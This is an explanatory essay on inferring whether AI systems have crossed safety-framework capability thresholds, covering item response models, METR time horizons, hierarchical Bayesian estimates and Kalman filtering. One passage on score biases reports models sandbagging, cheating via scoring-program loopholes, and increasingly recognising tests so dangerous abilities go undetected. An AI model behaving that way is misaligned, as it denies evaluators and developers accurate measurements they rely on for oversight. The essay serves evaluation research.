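# Estimating hidden AI capability thresholds from noisy evaluations, and how the estimates are revised

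## What is a capability threshold, and why can it not be read off a test?

In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had to say whether its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was doubling the pace of the company's own AI research, a level at which its safety policy requires a response. Anthropic concluded that it was not. The central estimate was a speed-up of 1.88 times, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits came out at 2 or higher, as the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

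A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework, or a government's rules, call for a response, such as stronger safeguards, tighter security, or further assessment before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, lists frameworks from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their thresholds mostly concern help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that runs without people. These frameworks work only if evaluators can tell when a system has reached a threshold, but no test measures this directly. Evaluators have to infer it from test results, and they revise their conclusions when tests improve or turn out to be flawed.

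A system's *capability level*, written $\theta$, is the hidden quantity behind its scores. The *capability threshold*, written $\tau$, is the value of $\theta$ at which a framework requires a response. An *indicator* is any observable result that bears on $\theta$, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a finding by experts who probe the system for dangerous abilities, or the result of a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the system's help. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out the system's best performance through prompts, tools, more computing power, further training or a better *scaffold*. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test showed and what the same system could do with better elicitation. An indicator reaches *saturation*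 when it has become so easy that it can no longer distinguish between strong systems.

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only the limits on what the model answers and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Rosalind got 78.3% of the questions right and Astra 63.3%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%, so most of the 15-point gap presumably comes from refusals rather than differences in knowledge.

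The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources, which for a sophisticated group may include removing a model's refusals. The relevant value of $\theta$ therefore depends on the attacker as well as the weights, and is lower for a novice with a chat window than for a well-funded team with engineers.

### Three separate unknowns

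The sentence "the model is below the threshold" combines three claims. The first is about the value of $\theta$ for the system. The second is about where the threshold falls on the scale of the tests, meaning the score that a system exactly at $\tau$ would get. The third, which is implied, is that the date on which $\theta$ first reaches $\tau$ is still in the future.

An evaluator can be fairly sure of a system's test results without knowing where the threshold lies. In biology, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's upper threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher result would have crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to the reverse case, since the policy gives a number and the dispute is mostly about whether the system's effect exceeds it.

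More evidence does not always reduce uncertainty about how capable a system is. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly unsure how to combine it.

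Anthropic has conceded in its S-1 (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public) that it has in the past not identified a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred", and that this may happen again, according to a passage thezvi quotes. The *detection lag* is the time between a crossing and when tests show it. The date of a crossing also depends on which system counts. The models behind the acceleration that METR described were unreleased, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A company can therefore have a model that crosses a threshold well before it sells one that does, or without ever selling one.

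### From a description of harm to a percentage

Frameworks usually describe their thresholds in terms of harm, which no test measures directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places a model at level CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next level, CB-2, requires that the model functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

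The indicators for Mythos 5.2 show how wide the gap is between test results and a threshold. Teams used the model on demanding scientific scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Somebody has to decide how many saved working days amount to replacing an expert, and that decision is itself an estimate with its own error. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic decided by weighing the whole set of tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company regarded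 as disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1, the reference point, "with some uncertainty".

The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers try to set thresholds more systematically. Many compare against human experts: if a novice using the model performs well below expert level on a key technical task, evaluators conclude that the barrier remains. The report acknowledges that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. A developer that has run a realistic simulation of an attack can check which score on a cheaper test corresponded to success in the simulation. Otherwise, it relies on specialists' judgment and adds a safety margin. Simulation links test scores to the outcome closest to actual harm, but it is very expensive, so developers will have few data points for calibration. It also leaves out obstacles that a real attacker would face,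 such as getting access to a laboratory and materials.

The result of a test can depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI uses 80% as an indicative line for "High" biological capability on the knowledge test described above. Rosalind scored 78.3%, or 85.0% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. With this adjustment, Infobae reports, the model passed the High line on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the High classification. The adjustment is deliberately generous, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong, so 85.0% is best read as a ceiling and 78.3% as a floor. Only the adjusted score passes the 80% line, whereas both scores would have passed a line at 75%.

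Even a threshold stated as a number takes judgement to apply. The threshold in Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 is a *sustained*, *AI-attributable* doubling in the pace of development, and both adjectives require judgement. METR estimated that scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. Both figures describe the same company in the same year, but neither measures the quantity in the threshold, because the 12 reflects people's impressions of their own output and the 1.9 reflects how much faster benchmark scores rose, whatever the cause.

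Developers can skip the translation when a new system scores consistently lower than an older one that they have already judged safe. Any flaw in the tests that affects both systems equally then doesn't affect the comparison. This method helps least in the most important cases, because the most capable system has no stronger predecessor, and close to a threshold even a small gain in score might correspond to a meaningful step towards danger. Developers can then often ask only the weaker question of whether they can rule out that a system has crossed the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety assessment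 of that model in autumn 2026 also could not rule out that it had crossed various thresholds.

### What goes into a score

Even with the line in place, a test result $y$ depends on more than capability:

$$y = f(\theta,\ \text{test version},\ \text{elicitation},\ \text{computing budget},\ \text{scorer}) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise, the part that changes from one run to the next for no systematic reason. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that most AI evaluation tacitly assumes something much simpler, a formula from early twentieth-century psychology called classical test theory:

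$$\phi = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(\theta, \varepsilon) = 0$$

The observed score $\phi$ equals the true score plus an error that averages zero and is uncorrelated with ability. If that holds, repeated testing converges on the truth. Jo and Wilson think it a tolerable assumption for people and a bad one for current AI systems, and for a single question $i$ they propose a fuller account:

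$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

In this version, $\theta_i$ is the true score on that one question, $s$ is the shift from its wording, $r$ is the shift from settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words, and $g$ is the shift from context, such as the standing instructions that precede the question. The dots stand for any further influences. None of these shifts has to average to zero.

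More testing reduces random error but not one-sided error. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80%, but a poor scaffold lowers its score by 6 points in every run. With 100 independent questions, the random error has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the evaluator might measure anything from the high sixties to the low eighties and would rightly be unsure. With 10,000 questions, the random error falls to about 0.4 points, and the evaluator reports 74%, give or take less than a point, confidently excluding the correct answer. In general, the expected squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, where $b$ is the one-sided error, $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise for one question and $n$ is the number of questions.

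Whether an error averages out depends on what the evaluator repeats. Running one question a hundred times averages out most of the randomness in the model's answers, but not the effect of the question's wording. Jo and Wilson note that benchmark authors normally write only one phrasing per question, so they don't sample the other wordings across which that effect might average out.

Weak elicitation, refusals and deliberate underperformance, which evaluators call sandbagging, all lower scores. Leaked answers raise scores, because a model that met the test questions in training can reproduce the solutions from memory. Cheating also raises them, as when a system exploits a loophole in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Faulty grading can raise or lower scores, so evaluators need to check both for bad work that was accepted and for good work that was rejected. A single evaluation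 can contain errors in both directions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge strategic underperformance unlikely. That check has since become harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra had.

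*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis on whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to, argues that a large number of mathematics tests should give a better estimate by the law of large numbers, even if each test has its own defects. This works for defects that differ from test to test, such as one benchmark's mislabelled answers, but not for defects the tests share. If one web crawl collected the answers to ten benchmarks, or all ten were run with the same weak scaffold, averaging the scores would not reduce the resulting error.

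### Revisions and new measurements

Every estimate carries two dates, the date it describes and the date on which someone published it. Write $\hat\theta_{t|s}$ for the estimate, published on date $s$, of a system's level at date $t$. A *vintage* is an estimate as it stood on the day of publication, which researchers keep so that they can compare later versions with it. A *revision* is the change between an earlier and a later estimate of the same system at the same date:

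$$\hat\theta_{t|s'} - \hat\theta_{t|s}, \qquad s' > s$$

A test of a newer system is a new measurement, and a higher result there says nothing about whether the old estimate was wrong.

On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on the World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The evaluator, SecureBio, had originally tested Astra with web search on and the comparison models with it off. Astra had not changed, and the original score still described its performance with web search, but that score was not comparable with the other models' scores.

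Judgements about thresholds are also revised. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in a private version that METR was allowed to read. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but held it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This revises a judgement about the same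 systems on the same date, and it seems to come less from new testing than from a second reader weighing numbers that Anthropic already had.

The 1.88 is a new measurement for a later system, Mythos 5.2. Comparing 1.97 with 1.88 would suggest that Anthropic's research slowed between July and November, but the company's card for Mythos 5.2 describes capabilities on a steeper trend than before.

Better tools make the distinction harder to apply. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test today and pass it next year with better tools. If those tools were available at the time of the first test and the testers neglected them, the higher score corrects the old estimate. If the tools did not exist yet, the old estimate may have been right for its date, and the system with its tools has since become more capable. Testers cannot tell which happened from the new score alone. Some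 developers therefore leave a margin for future improvements in technique, or treat a test result as valid only for a limited time.

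## How are test scores turned into an estimate of a hidden capability?

Evaluators need a common scale to compare AI systems that took different tests. They usually get one from an *item response model*, a statistical model that jointly estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks from a table of successes and failures. Psychologists developed these models for human exams, and AI researchers now use them with AI systems as the test-takers.

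Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the common two-parameter version. The probability that system $m$ succeeds at item $j$ is

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its slope. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, a system succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 88% at two units above and 95% at three. At one unit below, it succeeds 27% of the time. The chance of success plotted against ability forms an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A larger slope makes the middle steeper. With a slope of 3, a system only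 one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time.

Fitting the model means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed table most probable. Items that only the stronger systems pass get high difficulty estimates, and systems that pass difficult items get high ability estimates. A system that gets 60% on a hard test can therefore rank above one that gets 80% on an easy test.

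### Choosing a scale and stitching tests together

Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the analyst has to choose both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this choice for the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated measure of overall capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Their formula treats a whole benchmark as one item and its average score as the outcome:

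$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The published index uses a different zero and unit, which put GPT-5 at about 150. An analyst who refits the model with new data has to fix the scale in the same way, or a change of scale will look like a revised estimate of capability.

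Systems that took several benchmarks make it possible to place different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose all slopes are 1. System A took only an easy benchmark and scored 88%, which puts its capability 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. System B took only a hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. System C took both and scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one. The two benchmarks are therefore 2 units apart, so A and B are equally capable.

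Estimating the slopes as well requires several systems that were each tested on multiple benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore left out every system with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 systems, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible system-benchmark pairs. The fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions account for 71% of the variation in scores on average.

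Problems in the data can distort the estimates. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different systems. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that on agentic benchmarks, where a system works through many steps with tools, the test-taker is really a model plus a scaffold, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold. Most systems also still score close to zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. This makes it harder to place a capability threshold on the scale, because the hardest benchmarks are often the closest to the threshold.

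### Difficulty in minutes

METR's time horizon uses the same S-shaped curve, but METR does not have to estimate difficulty from AI results, because it measures how long skilled people take on each task:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

The human working time for the task is $t$, and $h$ is the system's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In item response terms, $\log t$ is the difficulty, $\log h$ is the ability and $\beta$ is the slope. The scale is based on units of time, so it needs no reference benchmark.

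The horizon for any other success rate follows from $h$ and $\beta$. For 80%, $\sigma(z) = 0.8$ when $z = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$. With natural logarithms,

$$\beta(\ln h - \ln t_{80}) = \ln 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

A system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if $\beta = 1$, but only 1 hour if $\beta = 0.6$. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability on shorter tasks. With $\beta = 1$, the 99% horizon is about 6 minutes, but this estimate depends heavily on the curve having exactly the assumed shape, because 99% is so far from the middle of the curve.

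The slope also affects the estimate of $h$, sometimes perversely. Editing METR's data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated time horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A single slope has to fit both very short tasks and long ones, and it may fit neither well. METR has revised its published horizons partly because of such modelling choices.

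The two scales agree fairly closely on the systems they share. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale, $C$, predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon, $h$, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their conversion formula, $h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$, gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40.

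### How noise in a score becomes uncertainty about capability

A very weak system and an extremely weak one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, and a very strong system and an extremely strong one both score 100% on an easy benchmark. A benchmark is in this respect like a sensor that works only within a certain range. How well it works at each point depends on the steepness of the curve. If $y$ is the score, the curve rises by

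$$\frac{dy}{dC} = \alpha\, y(1-y)$$

per unit of capability. Let $s$ be the typical noise in a score. Dividing the noise by the steepness converts it into uncertainty about capability:

$$\text{uncertainty in } C \approx \frac{s}{\alpha\, y(1-y)}$$

A toy model of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, adds constant noise to Epoch's curve. It translates a score of 50% into an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% into 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95% because the curve is flatter there, so the same noise in the score corresponds to a wider range of index values. The factor $y(1-y)$ falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, which makes the curve 5.3 times flatter and raises the uncertainty from 0.75 to about 4. These numbers imply a slope of about 0.2 per index point and noise of about 4 percentage points.

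Near the top, the symmetric "± 4" is misleading because equal changes in score correspond to unequal changes in the index. A system that scored 95% might have scored 99% with better luck, which corresponds to about 8 more index points, or 91% with equally bad luck, which corresponds to only about 3 fewer. Its capability could therefore be further above the estimate than below it, which matters when judging whether it may have passed a threshold.

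The toy model's simplifications can overstate or understate the uncertainty in the capability estimate. Real scores vary less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. If the only noise came from drawing $n$ equally difficult questions, $s$ would be $\sqrt{y(1-y)/n}$, and the uncertainty would grow by a factor of 2.3 between 50% and 95% instead of 5.3. But the model also treats the benchmark's difficulty and slope as known exactly, and assumes that a perfect system would score 100%, which can make the uncertainty look too small. If wrong answer keys capped the score at 95%, a result of 95% would set no upper limit on capability.

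Spreading a fixed number of questions over a wider range of difficulty lets a test measure a wider range of ability, but with less precision at each level. To decide whether $\theta$ is above $\tau$, an evaluator mainly needs questions whose difficulty is close to $\tau$. Adaptive tests find such questions automatically by choosing, after each answer, the question that would be most informative at the current estimate of $\theta$. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions chosen this way could replace several complete benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. Their benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, though, and doing the same for dangerous capabilities would first require a large set of well-calibrated questions.

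### Few tasks, in groups

Evaluators often have only a handful of tasks, because running a single one can cost hundreds of dollars. The data are also nested, with repeated runs within a task, tasks within a topic such as web security, and topics within a domain such as cyberattacks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a hierarchical Bayesian model for such data, meant to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

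A hierarchical model estimates a success rate for each group and, at the same time, how much the groups differ. Groups with little data then borrow information from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simplified version, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\hat p_g = w\,\bar y_g + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + s^2/n_g}$$

where $\bar y_g$ is the success rate observed in the group, $\mu$ the average over all groups, $v$ the true spread between groups, $s$ the noise in one task and $n_g$ the number of tasks. Suppose $\mu$ is 50%, $v$ is 10 percentage points and $s$ is 50. In a group of four tasks, the group's own result gets a weight of only 0.14, so four failures out of four lower the estimate from 50% to 43%. In a group of 100 tasks, the weight rises to 0.8.

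Estimating each group separately would have given 0% for the group of four, which could be falsely reassuring. But if a system is unusually good at one dangerous skill and the evaluator has only four tasks for that skill, pooling will lower the estimate towards the system's average, which can hide that strength.

Luettgau and colleagues also want evaluators to use Bayesian analysis to estimate the probability that a system's true success rate exceeds a threshold, rather than compare a single score with that threshold. They question whether, under a hypothetical threshold of 25% correct, a score of 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as risky. If a system solves 4 of 20 tasks and the evaluator initially considers every success rate equally plausible, the probability that its true success rate exceeds 25% is 37%, even though its score is only 20%. If it solves 5 of 20, the probability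 is 57%. Somebody still has to decide how high the probability may be before the developer has to respond.

The analysis can also include separate terms for testing conditions, such as reasoning effort. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the method, describes results on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks. Systems solved many tasks either every time or never. A statistical model that let the chance of success vary more between tasks fitted these results better than a plain binomial model, which treats runs like tosses of the same coin. More reasoning effort improved some systems' scores. Terms for testing conditions correct only for conditions that the evaluators varied and recorded, so they can't remove the effect of a weak scaffold used in every run.

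### Estimating capability after saturation

Once several systems solve nearly every task, no statistical model can separate them by their scores alone. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) proposes also using transcripts, the records of how each system solved the tasks.

The researchers tested the idea on past data. They grouped systems by half-year of release and used seven or eight systems from one half-year as references for eight systems from the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three strongest reference systems all solved it, and gave the methods under test only correct solutions to saturated tasks. They then fitted an item response model to the remaining, harder tasks and used its ability estimates as the true values for the methods to predict.

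The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which one showed more capability. Across 16 systems from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline without access to the transcripts. Its typical error was therefore about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time, or used features such as length, had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01 and did not reliably beat the baseline overall. Pairwise judging worked best in coding (0.14, against 2.14 for the baseline) and cybersecurity (0.26, against 1.39). In science and mathematics, its advantage was not statistically significant.

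The baseline is weak because it gives every new system the average ability of its predecessors. A forecast that assumed continued progress would presumably have beaten it too. More worryingly, the method failed when capability jumped in early 2025, as developers released the first wave of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models in that group by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Their mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37.

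Another obstacle is that developers of closed models usually don't release their models' reasoning. Hiding that text roughly tripled the error in coding and more than tripled it in cybersecurity and science. But even with reasoning hidden for all systems, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

### Does capability have a unit?

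All these methods place systems on a scale with equal units. A long-standing objection from the study of human intelligence is that these units come from the statistical model, not the data. Someone who gets 6 questions out of 10 right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not clearly 50% better. On an item response scale, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% as two, only because the analyst chose a particular S-curve. Other curves could fit about as well and would space the systems differently. Without the assumption that all items share the same shape of curve, the data support a ranking of the systems but not distances between them.

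Time horizons are measured in a real unit, minutes, but capability seems unlikely to be proportional to it. METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the increase between these two releases would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale the increase looks ordinary, but no data can determine which scale is right.

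Test design could distort the spacing too. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer systems are trained for. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizons began growing faster at around the same time. METR's task suite also combines very short tasks with much longer ones. If the longer tasks separate systems more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up once systems reached them. Both accelerations may therefore come partly from the tests, so the two results may not independently confirm that progress sped up.

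I think the objection has less force for thresholds than for rates of progress. Whether $\theta$ exceeds $\tau$ depends only on order, so any rescaling that preserves order gives the same answer, as long as it is applied to the threshold as well as the systems. The objection matters more for forecasts of a crossing date, because they depend on the rate of progress. Suppose a system's horizon grew from 4 to 8 hours in a year and the threshold is 32 hours. The crossing is 2 years away if the horizon keeps doubling every year, but 6 years away if it keeps growing by 4 hours a year.

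The spacing of the scale is easier to test with AI systems than with people, because an evaluator can give a system the same question hundreds of times without it remembering, and so observe its probability of success directly. The Stanford AIMS Lab argues in a textbook that this makes the axioms behind interval measurement testable. One axiom compares three systems, A, B and C, on three questions. If A does at least as well on question 2 as B does on question 1, and B does at least as well on question 3 as C does on question 2, then A must do at least as well on question 3 as C does on question 1. This always holds if ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, so a clear violation would count against the scale. As the lab acknowledges, passing the test would not show that skill at answering the questions is the ability that matters.

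### Is one number enough?

Ho and colleagues concede that capability is not really a single number. In their data, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark. They argue that one number still predicts most scores well, and that users who care about one domain can fit the statistical model to benchmarks from that domain. Fitting by domain seems necessary for dangerous capabilities, because a general index could stay flat while a system's skill in biology rose.

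Estimating several skills separately requires more data than is available. A version of the index with four separate skills predicts held-out scores much better than a single number does, but only 6% of its system-benchmark pairs had scores. The analysts had to add assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family tend to improve, before repeated runs produced the same four skills. Even then, 4 of 10 runs placed the human comparison groups differently from the other six, which moved some forecast dates by months or years.

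Having few systems to test makes it hard to fit even a model with a single ability. Human exams have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI benchmarks may have tens or hundreds of systems, many of them similar to one another. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that classical fitting methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few systems or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

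One cause is that when a question happens to divide the systems perfectly, with all the stronger ones passing and all the weaker ones failing, the best-fitting slope is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their systems into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of that steepness in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. When the researchers added prior assumptions that discourage extreme slopes, these figures rose to 68% and 76%.

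Estimates of systems' abilities seem to be more reliable than estimates of questions' properties. In simulations reported in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding questions made the ability estimates more accurate, while adding systems mainly improved the question estimates and left the accuracy of the ability estimates about the same. This makes sense because each system may answer thousands of questions, but each question has answers from only a few dozen or a few hundred systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to get more information from each answer by using both whether a system chose the correct option and the probability it assigned to that option.

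For a threshold $\tau$, the difficulty of the tasks matters as much as the ability of the systems. An evaluator who uses certain difficult tasks to place $\tau$ on the scale relies on their estimated difficulties. These are among the least certain estimates in the fit because few systems have passed those tasks.

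## How does a state-space model track a hidden level over time?

Item response models treat each AI system as a separate test-taker and ignore when it came out. But before new scores arrive, evaluators who test a developer's best system every quarter usually have last quarter's estimate and a rough idea of how fast the developer's systems have been improving. A *state-space model* combines this knowledge with the new scores. It has one equation for how a hidden level changes over time and another for how observations depend on that level. It also estimates the level between tests, which is useful because developers can't run evaluations constantly, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out.

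### The two equations

The simplest version is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + d + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, q)$$

$$y_{jt} = \theta_t + b_j + \varepsilon_{jt}, \qquad \varepsilon_{jt} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, r_j)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the capability level of the developer's best system in quarter $t$. It changes as the developer replaces one system with another. The *drift* $d$ is the average gain per quarter. The *shock* $\eta_t$, with variance $q$, is the actual gain minus that average. In the second equation, $y_{jt}$ is the reading of indicator $j$, converted from a raw score to the scale of $\theta$. The indicator's bias $b_j$ is constant, and its noise $\varepsilon_{jt}$ has variance $r_j$.

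A shock permanently changes the hidden level, while noise affects only one reading. If a score is 5 points higher than expected because capability jumped, the next scores will be high too, but if the cause was noise, they will fall back towards the old path. The analyst can't tell from one high score which happened, so they attribute part of the 5 points to a shock and the rest to noise, based on how large each usually is.

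*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), which uses the same kind of equations inside a language model, describes the random noise terms as a compact way to represent uncertainty and whatever the equations leave out. A state-space model can therefore include these terms without assuming that AI progress is random.

### Predict, compare, weigh, update

The *Kalman filter* is a procedure that updates the estimate of the hidden level after each reading. Its answer is exact if both equations are linear and all the noise is normally distributed. As before, $\hat\theta_{t|s}$ is the estimate for quarter $t$ from data up to quarter $s$, and $P_{t|s}$ is the variance of its error. With one indicator, each quarter takes four steps:

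$$\begin{aligned}
\text{predict:}\quad & \hat\theta_{t|t-1} = \hat\theta_{t-1|t-1} + d, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = P_{t-1|t-1} + q \\
\text{compare:}\quad & v_t = y_t - b - \hat\theta_{t|t-1} \\
\text{weigh:}\quad & K_t = \frac{P_{t|t-1}}{P_{t|t-1} + r} \\
\text{update:}\quad & \hat\theta_{t|t} = \hat\theta_{t|t-1} + K_t v_t, \qquad P_{t|t} = (1 - K_t)\,P_{t|t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

The surprise $v_t$ is the difference between the reading and the prediction. The gain $K_t$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the surprise added to the estimate. It is close to 1 when the prediction was uncertain and the test is precise, and close to 0 in the opposite case. In a quarter without a test, the analyst does only the first step, the prediction, and the variance grows by $q$.

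In this invented example, a developer's best system starts at an estimated level of 150, with variance 4. The drift is 4 points a quarter, the shock variance is 2.25, the observation variance is 4, the test has no bias, and the capability threshold $\tau$ is 157.

The prediction for the first quarter is 154, with variance 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. The new system then gets a score equivalent to 156, which is 2 points above the prediction. The gain is 6.25/10.25 = 0.61, so the estimate rises by 1.2 points to 155.2. The variance falls to 2.44, a standard deviation of 1.56. The probability that the system is above the threshold is

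$$P(\theta_t > \tau) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \hat\theta_{t|s}}{\sqrt{P_{t|s}}}\right)$$

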